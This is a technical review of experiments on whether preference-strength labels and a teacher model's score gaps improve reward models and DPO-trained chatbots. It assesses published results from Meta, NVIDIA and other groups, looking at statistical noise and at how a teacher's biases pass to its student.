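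The model also assumes that the noise has the same shape and spread for every pair. The shape seems to matter little, since Agresti got similar results for the ribbons with a normal curve in place of the logistic one, after allowing for the different units. The spread matters more. Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5 and 1.5, and everyone calls the corrected spelling error "slightly better". The best-fitting gap is then 1. If they call the corrected medical advice "much better", its gap will be larger, so ordinal regression can separate two improvements that look identical in plain comparisons. But at a gap of 1, the model also predicts that 18% of annotators will prefer the misspelt version, when practically nobody does. To represent a small difference that everyone can see, the model would have to learn how noisy the judgements are for each pair as well as the size of the gap.

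## Do strength labels make reward models rank answers better?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs where it gives the preferred answer the higher score. If strength labels contain useful information, training on them should raise ranking accuracy. In most published comparisons with the pairwise loss, the gain is about one percentage point, and few of these gains are clearly larger than noise.

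The noise has two sources. A test set is a limited sample of pairs, so a model can do well on it by luck. Training is also partly random, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the new layer vary from run to run. Researchers can estimate the first kind of noise from the size of the test set, but to measure the second they would have to train each model several times, which is expensive and rarely done.

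### Margins at Meta

Touvron and colleagues tested margins on the reward model that scored Llama 2's answers for helpfulness. They report its accuracy for each grade of preference, in percent:

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small (1 to 0) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
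| Large (3 to 0) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The small margins raised overall accuracy by 0.5 points, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that they help. Only pairs on which the models with and without small margins disagree contribute to this difference. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set has at most about 14,000 pairs. If the two models disagree on 10% of 14,000 pairs, a 0.5-point lead means that the model with margins is right on 735 of those 1,400 pairs and wrong on 665. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time, even without any randomness in training.

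The pattern across grades is more informative. With large margins, accuracy rises most on the clearest pairs, by 1.6 points, which makes sense because those pairs have the largest margin. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on these pairs matters most for improving the chatbot. The 0.2-point loss on near-ties is too small to take seriously, since it would be about nine pairs if near-ties made up a third of the test set. Small margins raised accuracy on near-ties by 0.5 points even though their margin is zero, so that gain must be either luck or an indirect effect of training on the other pairs.

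*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta removed the margin because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but gives no figures. The explanation is plausible, since a reward model trained on more comparisons can learn more about strength by generalising across pairs, which leaves less for the grades to add. However, more of the answer pairs also became near-ties as Llama 2 improved. The margin is zero or small for near-ties, so it had fewer pairs to act on.

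Meta may also have kept using the grades to filter training data. For Llama 3, it removed pairs with "similar responses", the phrase Touvron and colleagues use for pairs that annotators graded "negligibly better / unsure". If the phrase means the same thing in both reports, Meta replaced the margin with a crude weight, since discarding a near-tie gives it a weight of zero. Annotators also edited some of the chosen answers to improve them, which produced rankings of three answers. These rankings contain some information about strength, because the edited answer must be further ahead of the rejected one than the original chosen answer was.

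### Weights and ratings in HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the most complete comparison on a single dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for one epoch on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference with each of the pairwise, margin and weighted losses. They also trained a regression model to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that annotators gave each answer separately. This model also learns about preference strength, because the difference between two ratings shows how much more helpful annotators found one answer than the other.

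Their test was RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The overall score is the average of the accuracies in its four categories. One category, "Chat-Hard", contains pairs in which both answers look good.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
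| Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then pairwise loss | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margins | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then weights | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The weighted loss beat the pairwise loss by 1.2 points. Each overall score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so this is about the smallest difference the benchmark can detect between two models. Scores also vary between training runs, which Wang and colleagues measured by accident. They found that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts overlapped with RewardBench, removed them, and retrained the model that had scored 93.7. The new score was 93.3. If that change is very small, as they say, the 0.3-point difference between regression and the weighted loss is no more meaningful.

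The category scores are another reason for caution. All three methods that use strength scored 2.7 to 4.1 points higher than the pairwise loss on Safety and 1.9 to 3.1 points lower on Reasoning. The single pairwise run may have been unusually weak on Safety and strong on Reasoning. That is more likely than strength labels helping with one at the expense of the other, because the pattern disappears in the bottom half of the table.

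The way Wang and colleagues selected their models adds to the uncertainty. For each run, they scored up to four saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best one. This raises the scores of all the methods, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them, but it means RewardBench was no longer an independent test. They also tried three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model. The margin and weighted losses did best with the middle rate, but the pairwise loss did best with the highest, so it might have improved further with an even higher one.

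Regression ranks answers well even though it never compares them, because accurate ratings also tend to put answers in the right order. If every predicted rating is within half a point of the true one, any two answers whose true ratings differ by more than a point will be ranked correctly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows more generally that reducing the average squared error of the scores lowers an upper bound on ranking errors. Close pairs benefit least, because a small error is enough to reverse them.

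Starting from the regression model raised the score of all three comparison losses. Only the weighted loss improved on the regression model, by 0.7 points, while further training with the pairwise loss slightly lowered the score. Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. To support this, they repeated the last step with comparisons derived from the ratings, which gave 92.9 instead of 93.7. Reversing the order, with weighted comparisons first and regression second, gave 92.2, less than regression alone. They attribute this to mismatched scales, since the comparison model's rewards ran from about −35 to 5 and the ratings from 0 to 4.

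These second-stage results provide little evidence about the value of strength labels themselves. The regression model has already learned from ratings, so even the version that finishes with the pairwise loss has used information about strength.

Wang and colleagues also used the three comparison losses to train a chatbot directly with DPO. They tested it on two benchmarks where a language model compares the chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the pairwise, margin and weighted versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of nearly 3 points on each side. The weighted version came first on MT Bench, with 8.74 out of 10 compared with 8.66 for the pairwise version, but the researchers had used that benchmark to help choose which versions to keep. They describe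 the weighted loss as the best of the three and as evidence for modelling preference strength. The results don't support this, because the differences on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard are far smaller than the errors.

### The best loss changes with the model

Afsharrad and colleagues compared more losses on more models, but each model was much smaller than NVIDIA's. They trained three base models on HelpSteer2 and on its successor HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for margins, weights, soft labels and their best method, which is ordinal regression with the likelihood loss and symmetric thresholds.

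| Base model | Training data | Margins | Weights | Soft labels | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| Mistral-7B | HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| Mistral-7B | HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
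| Zephyr-7B | HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

They also tested all these models on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. Of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and test across the two benchmarks, symmetric ordinal regression came first in seven, weights in two, and margins, soft labels and the all-threshold loss in one each.

The individual wins mean little. The Mistral and Zephyr models are both versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, yet soft labels on HelpSteer2 gave 69.4 with one and 80.7 with the other. No obvious property of soft labels would explain this difference, so much of it is probably due to chance in training. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so their results can't show how much.

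However, a robustness test they ran provides a rough yardstick. When they added errors to the grades, RewardBench averages ranged from 80.8 to 84.6, and they describe these scores as not meaningfully different. In the seven cases where symmetric ordinal regression came first, its lead over the best of margins, weights and soft labels exceeded this 3.8-point range only once, with a lead of 4.1 points for Llama on HelpSteer2. On RM-Bench, the same test gave a range of 2.6 points, and the largest lead was 1.7.

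Averages over all six models are more reliable. If we first average the two benchmarks for each model, ordinal regression beats margins by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.6, and weights by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9. So ordinal regression was probably somewhat better in these experiments. Weights and margins were about equal, unlike in NVIDIA's experiments, where weights did better. Ordinal regression with six independent thresholds was worse than both on average, so learning the thresholds from data doesn't guarantee an improvement.

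These tables have no results for the pairwise loss, so they can't show whether strength labels help at all. The only comparison with the pairwise loss is in a separate error analysis of Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. The pairwise model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, and the ordinal model misranked 282. Sampling error can't explain a difference of 151 pairs, which is about 5% of the benchmark.

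This would be the largest benefit from strength labels in any of these experiments, but the error count seems inconsistent with the main results. Making 282 errors on the 2,985 pairs would give the ordinal model an accuracy of 90.6%. In the main results, the same method with the same base model and training data exceeds 90% only on Chat, and scores 80.4% on Reasoning and 72.8% on Chat-Hard. The 282 errors therefore presumably come from a different version of the model or from only part of the benchmark. If the researchers chose the two versions differently, that could account for some of the gap.

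### Role-play, and a test without strength labels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a newer comparison, which uses chatbots that play characters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 31,000 role-play examples, then on a mixture of these and an equal amount of general preference data. They call one baseline a Bradley-Terry model "with margin", but its formula is a weighted loss with INF's weights of 1, 3 and 10.

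With role-play data alone, the weighted loss ranked 71.0% of pairs correctly and the pairwise loss ranked 70.4%. With mixed data, the figures were 75.3% and 73.8%. The researchers also measured how often the highest-scoring of five to ten answers was one that annotators had labelled good. Here the weighted loss led by 0.7 points with role-play data and by 2.2 points with mixed data. This test has only 500 questions, so the larger lead is 11 questions, which could easily be chance.

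The weighted loss was ahead on every measure in both settings, which is mildly encouraging. But adding general data improved the pairwise model's ranking accuracy by 3.4 points, far more than the weights did. The researchers also replaced the pairwise loss with their own probabilistic loss on a larger Qwen model, and accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points across benchmarks, although both losses use only which answer won, not how strongly it was preferred. So a gain of a point or two after a change of loss is not, by itself, evidence that the model learned from preference strength.

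Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at the company Skywork, report in *Skywork-Reward* that the plain pairwise loss consistently outperformed several alternatives designed to increase the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. These included a hinge loss, which stops increasing the gap once it reaches a set size, and a focal loss, which gives more weight to pairs that are harder to rank correctly. A developer can use losses like these without knowing how strongly anyone preferred an answer.

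The result is therefore evidence against elaborate losses, but it is weak evidence for or against strength labels. Skywork's data wouldn't have been well suited to testing them anyway. Of its 81,973 pairs, about 73% came from the Magpie datasets, where another reward model, ArmoRM, had chosen the better answer. Only 9% came from HelpSteer2, which has human grades.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* doesn't settle the question either. Its margins came from the score gaps of ten reward models, so any improvement could come from averaging the models' judgements rather than from knowing how strongly people felt.

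Leaderboards are no better as evidence. On 1 October 2024, NVIDIA's best model, trained with weights, scored 94.1 on RewardBench, and Skywork's best, trained with the pairwise loss, scored 93.8. Wang and colleagues found that the two scored within about 2 points of each other on the parts of Chat-Hard labelled by people, but that Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4. They suggest that Skywork's model had learned GPT-4's preferences, because some of its training labels came from GPT-4. A labeller effect that large would hide any effect of the loss.

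### Why do the experiments disagree?

The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Weights added 1.2 points when NVIDIA had fewer than 7,000 pairs, and margins added 0.5 when Meta had hundreds of thousands. But these experiments also differ in their base models, losses, annotators and tests. In the role-play results, by contrast, weights helped more with twice as much data, though the added data was of a different kind. To isolate the effect of data size, someone would have to train reward models with the pairwise loss and with a strength-based loss on, say, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 pairs from one dataset. Meta may have done something similar, since it mentions diminishing improvements, but without its figures others can't tell how quickly the benefit shrank.

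The evidence that label quality matters is better. Wang and colleagues retrained the model that had scored 93.7, this time keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and the score fell to 92.7. When they also averaged all the annotators' grades instead of the three closest, it fell to 92.3. Cleaning the labels made about as much difference as switching from the pairwise to the weighted loss. However, poor filtering also makes the labels less accurate about which answer is better, so this doesn't show that the weighted loss is especially sensitive to errors in strength.

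The good, normal and bad labels in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* offer a more direct comparison, because the researchers added them to a method that already worked without them. For general data, a language model assigned the labels and people made simple corrections. With these labels, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points at all four model sizes on a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, but fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench:

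| Model size (parameters) | Checkable answers, without labels | With labels | RewardBench, without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 61.3 | 62.4 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| 14 billion | 64.3 | 65.6 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| 32 billion | 66.1 | 67.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| 72 billion | 64.3 | 66.4 | 89.3 | 89.1 |

The researchers suspect that the labelling was reliable where answers are plainly right or wrong and noisy elsewhere. For role-play, where they had detailed manual labels, accuracy improved on every measure. This fits their explanation, although they did not test it by labelling the same answers both ways. Both results were consistent across four model sizes, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

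Uneven tuning is another problem. Wang and colleagues used margins of 1, 2 and 3, close to Meta's large margins, which did no better overall than its small ones. Smaller margins might have worked better on HelpSteer2, so the tie between the margin and pairwise losses may show only that one choice of margins did not help. Similarly, INF got better results with steeper weights, so NVIDIA's weights may not have been the best.

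Afsharrad and colleagues adjusted the penalty on their thresholds for each model and dataset, and tried five learning rates for the thresholds. They describe no comparable search for the best margins, weights or soft labels, so part of the 2-point advantage could come from tuning. This doesn't refute their claim that learned thresholds save developers from choosing numbers by hand.

They also trained every model for eight passes through the data, while Meta and NVIDIA used one pass to avoid overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that a second pass made their comparison models worse. Long training should be especially bad for margins and weights, which keep widening the gaps on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Choosing the version with the best validation accuracy would limit the damage. Overfitting also can't be the full explanation, because soft labels had the lowest average of the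 four methods in the table, even though they have a finite target and should work well with long training.

### What ranking accuracy can miss

Even a real improvement can look small if the test labels are noisy. Suppose a test label matches the majority's preference 70% of the time. When a reward model learns to rank one more pair the way the majority does, it has a 70% chance of gaining a correct answer on the test and a 30% chance of losing one. Its measured accuracy therefore rises by only 40% of the real improvement:

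measured gain = (2 × 0.7 − 1) × real gain

On such a test, the 0.5 points that Llama 2 gained from small margins would represent a real gain of 1.25 points. On near-ties, where labels might match the majority only 55% of the time, the measured gain would be a tenth of the real gain. Meta's comparison may therefore understate the benefit of margins, but it also understates any damage they did on near-ties.

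Ranking accuracy is a limited test of strength labels because it ignores the size of the gap between two answers' scores, which is what the labels describe. If a reward model already ranks correct medical advice above dangerous advice, learning to put a much larger gap between them does not raise its accuracy. Strength labels can raise accuracy only indirectly, for example by directing training towards pairs with more reliable labels.

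In one test, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every grade in the HelpSteer2 training data up or down by one step. A slight preference for A could become a tie or a moderate preference for A, but never a preference for B. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% with the altered grades and 84.3% with the original ones, so ranking accuracy seems to depend little on the exact grade of each pair. However, the altered grades still contained some information about strength, because strong preferences still had higher grades on average than slight ones. A stricter test would be to shuffle the strengths completely without changing which answer is preferred, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from strength.

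### What developers use now

The pairwise loss is still the norm. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models trained on comparisons. Lambert says the canonical reward model is derived from the Bradley-Terry model.

Some recent reward models do use strength, usually as a weight. *AdaJudge* (2026) weights each pair by the square root of its preference strength. For strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are about 1, 1.4 and 1.7, so a strong preference counts for less than twice as much as a slight one. With INF's weights it counts for ten times as much, so developers still disagree widely about how much more strong preferences should count. *AdaJudge* also reduces the loss on pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly. Pairs with clear preferences tend to be the easy ones, so this further limits their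 influence.

Strength plays a larger role in choosing training data. NVIDIA discarded pairs whose average grade was zero, and Meta apparently discarded near-ties for Llama 3. For the Magpie pairs in Skywork's data, ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones. Liu and colleagues then trained on the resulting data with the plain pairwise loss. Information about strength can therefore affect a reward model substantially even when the loss function doesn't use it.

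## What does a model learn from a teacher's score gaps?

If a dataset doesn't record how strong each preference is, a developer can estimate the strength by having another model score both answers and taking the gap between the scores. The model that supplies these gaps is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. A teacher is usually cheaper than annotators and can score pairs that nobody has compared. But because the student is trained on the teacher's gaps rather than the true ones, it may also learn the teacher's errors.

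Most of the experiments train a chatbot with DPO instead of a separate reward model. Their results are still relevant to reward models, because DPO trains the chatbot's probabilities to act as rewards, so the student chatbot has reward gaps too.

### Three ways to use a gap

Let g be the teacher's gap between answers A and B, and d the student's. The most direct method is regression, which Fisch and colleagues use to train a chatbot on the gaps of a reward model:

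loss = (g − d)²

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses the loss −log σ(d − m), where the margin m rises with the gap g. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) turns the gap into a target probability σ(γg) and uses it as a soft label in training. The developer chooses γ, which converts the teacher's units into units of reward.

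Suppose the teacher's gap is 2.5, with m also at 2.5 and γ at 1. The table shows how hard each loss pulls the student's gap upwards:

| Student's gap | Regression | Margin | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | −3.00 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

Training with regression or a target probability brings the student's gap to the teacher's, while training with a margin keeps widening it beyond that. Regression penalizes errors in large gaps much more than a loss based on probabilities does. If the teacher gives a gap of 5 and the student gives 10, the regression loss is 25, but the matching probabilities are 99.3% and 99.995%, so a loss based on probabilities is almost unaffected.

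### Which errors pass to the student?

Suppose the teacher's gap has three parts:

g = a × t + b × x + noise

Here t is the true gap, a is a scale factor, x is how much longer A is than B, and b is the undeserved credit that the teacher gives for length. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to anything the student can detect. Averaged over the noise, the regression loss is

(a × t + b × x − d)² + variance of the noise

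The student can't change the variance, so the best it can do is set d to a × t + b × x. This removes the noise, but even with more data, the scale factor and the length bias remain. For example, if the true gap is 1, the teacher doubles every gap, and A's extra length adds 0.5, the student learns a gap of 2.5. It then predicts that 92% of people prefer A, when 73% do. If B were longer by the same amount, the student would learn a gap of 1.5 and predict 82%.

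The noise in the teacher's score gaps averages out only if the student sees many similar pairs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 100 such pairs reduces it to about 0.1. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so its "noise" consists of fixed errors, which a large student can memorise if it goes over the data several times. A small student can detect length much more easily than a wrong drug dose, so it may copy the teacher's length bias more faithfully than the rest of the gap.

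Noise in a teacher's score gaps biases a student trained on target probabilities, even after averaging. Suppose the teacher gives gaps of 1 and 5 to two similar pairs whose true gap is 3. Regression on the gaps recovers their average, 3. The corresponding target probabilities are 73.1% and 99.3%, which average 86.2%, equivalent to a gap of only 1.83. Noise therefore makes the student underconfident about strong preferences, which could partly offset a teacher's exaggeration.

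The effect of a margin depends on where the labels come from. Suppose people supply the labels and 75% of them prefer A, while the teacher supplies a margin of g for labels that favour A and −g for labels that favour B. The two pulls balance when

0.75 × σ(g − d) = 0.25 × σ(d − g)

which gives d = g + log 3. The student adds the evidence from the labels to the teacher's gap. Even a perfect teacher, with a gap of 1.10, leads to a student gap of 2.20 and a prediction of 90%, because the same preference counts twice. Any error in the teacher's gap passes through in full. If the teacher also supplies the labels, as in most of the experiments by Amini and colleagues, the labels never disagree with the margins, so only regularisation and generalisation limit the gap.

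### Overconfident classifiers produce overconfident students

Researchers have tested this kind of copying on image classifiers, where they can check every prediction against a correct label. In knowledge distillation, a student classifier learns to match the probabilities that a teacher, usually a larger one, gives to each class. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Kim, Park and colleagues divided the teacher's raw scores by 1.5 before converting them to probabilities. This shrinks the gap between any two classes' scores by a third without changing their order, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same.

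They then measured overconfidence, the part of ECE that comes from groups of predictions where confidence exceeds accuracy. The results, in percentage points, for two pairs of networks are:

| Teacher and student | Teacher before | Teacher after | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 2.9 |

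In both cases, the student's overconfidence fell by about as much as the teacher's, as the derivation predicts for an error of scale. Student accuracy also rose slightly, from 72.7% to 73.7% and from 75.3% to 75.9%. But ShuffleNetV1 was 8.5 points overconfident after learning from a teacher that was only 1.2 points overconfident, so not all of a student's overconfidence comes from its teacher. Some of the rest probably comes from training partly on the correct labels, which amount to targets of 100%.

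Kim, Park and colleagues also compared 17 teachers. For one student network, the teacher's calibration error explained 92% of the variation in the student's accuracy, while the teacher's own accuracy explained 68%. However, the best teacher was not always the best calibrated one. Shrinking the scores of ResNet32x4 made it slightly underconfident, and so worse calibrated by the same measure, but its student's calibration improved. An underconfident teacher may help balance the overconfident labels.

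Earlier work also found that a teacher's calibration can affect its student. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, found that larger teachers could be too overconfident for a student to imitate well, but that after a simple recalibration, larger teachers produced better students. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that an overconfident teacher affects the calibration of a student that mimics its outputs directly. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) found that ordinary distillation from an accurate but poorly calibrated teacher produced a poorly calibrated student.

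*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. This is compatible with the other results. A student can copy a teacher's overconfidence and still fail to match the calibration of a well-calibrated teacher, because the student also makes mistakes that the teacher doesn't.

A reward model that compares two answers is a classifier with two classes, so the same mechanism should apply. The main difference is that people disagree about which answer is better, whereas an image of a cat has a correct label. A teacher can therefore be too confident even when it picks the answer that most people prefer.

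### Which errors can tuning remove?

Dividing every score by 1.5 corrects an error of scale only if the error is the same everywhere. In reinforcement learning, changing β, the penalty for leaving the reference policy, can also correct a uniform error, because a teacher that doubles every gap has the same effect as a correct teacher with half the β. Developers may make this correction without noticing, since they usually try several values of β and keep the best. Fisch and colleagues, for example, tried seven values from 0.01 to 100.

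Doubling β corrects the average gap in the earlier example but doesn't remove the length bias. The student's gaps were 2.5 when the better answer was longer and 1.5 when it was shorter. With β doubled, they act like gaps of 1.25 and 0.75, so length still matters as much relative to quality as it did before.

A single β also can't correct a scale that varies by prompt. If the teacher doubles the gaps between recipes but gets the gaps between medical answers right, doubling β to correct the recipe gaps makes a true gap of 3 between two medical answers act like a gap of 1.5. The developer would need a separate β for each kind of prompt, and setting them would require knowing how the teacher's scale varies.

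A student that learns only which answer the teacher prefers is unaffected by the teacher's scale, even if the scale varies by prompt, as long as the scale factor is positive. But bias can still reverse the teacher's preference. If the true gap is 0.2 and the worse answer is longer, the teacher that doubles gaps and adds 0.5 for length gives a gap of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the student learns that the worse answer is better.

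When a teacher scores the worse answer slightly higher, discarding the size of the gap makes the student's error worse. A student trained by regression learns a gap of −0.1 and predicts that 52.5% of people prefer the worse answer, which is nearly a tie. A student trained only on the order gets the same label as it would for an enormous gap. If the teacher's reversals are mostly among close pairs, the size of the gap helps identify which labels not to trust.

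### Distilling a reward model into a chatbot

Fisch and colleagues prove that regression on a teacher's score gaps gives the same policy as reinforcement learning on the teacher's rewards, provided the pairs cover every possible answer. The pairs don't need labels, so the developer can generate as many as they can score. The teacher can also be larger than the student. Because the teacher's scores are finite, the regression targets are finite too, which avoids the infinite gaps that DPO can produce.

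Finite targets alone don't require a teacher. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses regression with the same target for every pair, as if a teacher had scored every winner equally far ahead. These targets can conflict when pairs overlap. If C beats B and B beats A, a target of 1 for each pair puts C ahead of A by 2. Adding a comparison in which C beats A, also with a target of 1, reduces that lead to 1.33 in the best fit, even though it is further evidence that C is better. A teacher that scores each answer once can't cause this problem, because its gap between C and A always equals the sum of its gaps between C and B and between B and A.

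For their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its scores as the truth. They relabelled all the pairs with it, then picked biased training sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won in 20% of the pairs in one set, 30% in the next, and so on up to 80%. In the full data, summaries that were at least 10% longer won 61% of the time, so the sets that favoured short summaries were the most misleading.

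In the simplest version of distillation, the teacher was a reward model trained on the same biased set. The ensemble version used five teachers, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. This version is pessimistic because, in theory, the goal is a policy that improves on the reference policy even according to the teacher that scores it lowest. In practice, the loss for each batch uses the teacher that the student matches best, plus a penalty that keeps the student close to the reference policy.

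According to the oracle, both versions gave better summaries than DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less. The ensemble generally did best in these cases, and the single teacher did best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. DPO with the pessimistic penalty but no teacher did no better than distillation, so the penalty alone can't explain the improvement.

The single teacher did better than DPO trained on the same biased labels. This shows that copying a biased teacher's finite score gaps can work better than fitting the biased labels directly. It doesn't show that distillation removes the bias, so it is consistent with the derivation, which implies that a teacher trained on biased data should pass on the bias.

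The ensemble seems to reduce the bias. When the data favoured short summaries, the teacher that best matched the student was often one trained to favour long ones. But the researchers already knew that length was the problem and designed the teachers to address it. When they built an ensemble from checkpoints of one reward model, they saw no gain. Someone who knows the bias could also train a single teacher on a balanced subset, but the comparison did not include this option. An ensemble offers little protection against an unforeseen bias that every teacher shares.

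With ordinary data, the benefit was small. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, a language model judge preferred the ensemble student to the starting chatbot 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the single-teacher student and 64.2% for the DPO chatbot. When the judge compared the students directly with the DPO chatbot, the ensemble student won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while the single-teacher student won and lost equally often, at 48.2% each.

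### Gaps as margins

Amini and colleagues mostly set the margin to the logarithm of the teacher's gap. In their first task, a chatbot learns to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scores each review from 0 to 2. The log of a gap below 1 is negative, so the "margin" often makes the loss more lenient. At a tie, the pull of a label with this margin is g / (1 + g):

| Teacher's gap | Margin | Pull at a tie |
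|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The scoring rule gives negative reviews scores below 0.5 and positive reviews scores above 1.5. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore always have a gap below 0.5 and a margin below −0.69, while two with opposite sentiments have a gap above 1 and a small positive margin. So in this task, the method works more like a weight that reduces the influence of near-ties than like a required gap.

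The researchers trained many models with different penalties and looked at those with the best trade-offs, meaning that no other model had both a higher reward and a smaller departure from the reference policy. The margin method produced all of these models with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs and 66% of them with 7,500 pairs, and DPO produced the rest. In a second task, reducing toxic text, the margin method produced all of the best models with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% of them with 10,000 pairs. With the two smaller datasets in that task, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the margin method cut it by almost half.

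These effects are large, but the same classifiers supplied the gaps and defined success. The experiments therefore show that gaps help when the teacher is right by definition, but they can't show what happens when the teacher makes mistakes.

The third task, summarising Reddit posts, used human ratings on a seven-point scale, with GPT-4 as the judge. The margin method won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons with DPO on 100 prompts, at five settings of randomness in the chatbot's output. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%, and one such result in five is weak evidence that the margin method is better.

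Using the raw gap as the margin also beat DPO in the film-review task, but the models had to move further from the reference policy. They reached a reward of about 0.8 at a distance of about 1, compared with a distance of 0.4 when the margin was the log of the gap. The log is an increasing function, so both versions rank the preferences by strength in the same order. The difference in results shows that the margin method is sensitive to the scale of the teacher's scores.

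### Gaps as target probabilities

In the method of Kim, Seo and colleagues, γ sets how often the better answer should win. On a ten-point scale, a γ of 0.5 gives a target of 62% for a gap of 1 and 82% for a gap of 3, while a γ of 2.2 gives 90% and 99.9%. The researchers chose γ by its effect on ranking accuracy. But a student that matched its targets perfectly would rank every pair the same way at any positive γ, so accuracy is a poor guide to which targets are true. Checking how often people agree at each gap would be more direct.

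They trained chatbots on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated each answer from 1 to 10. In SHP, the score was the number of positive votes minus negative votes that an answer received on Reddit. Votes are an obvious example of a scale that varies by prompt, because a small difference in quality can produce a gap of 300 votes in a busy forum and 6 in a quiet one. MT-bench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 scores chatbots out of 10, gave these results:

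| Chatbot | Data | Before preference training | DPO | Target probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The improvements with UltraFeedback are small for a benchmark of 160 questions, and GPT-4 was both teacher and judge. The SHP results are more convincing because the improvements are larger and the teacher was independent of the judge. These results suggest that score gaps can help even when their scale is poor, perhaps because the target probability can't rise above 100% however many votes an answer gets.

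Much of that improvement may come from giving less weight to near-ties. When the researchers dropped the 43% of SHP pairs with the smallest differences and trained the 7B model with plain DPO, it scored 7.08, which is 80% of the improvement from 6.49 to 7.23. But with UltraFeedback, dropping close pairs lowered the score to about 7.0. Softer targets alone don't seem to help. When every UltraFeedback pair had the same modest soft label, the 7B model scored 7.12, below DPO's 7.40. So the variation in the targets probably matters, although each comparison appears to be based on a single training run.

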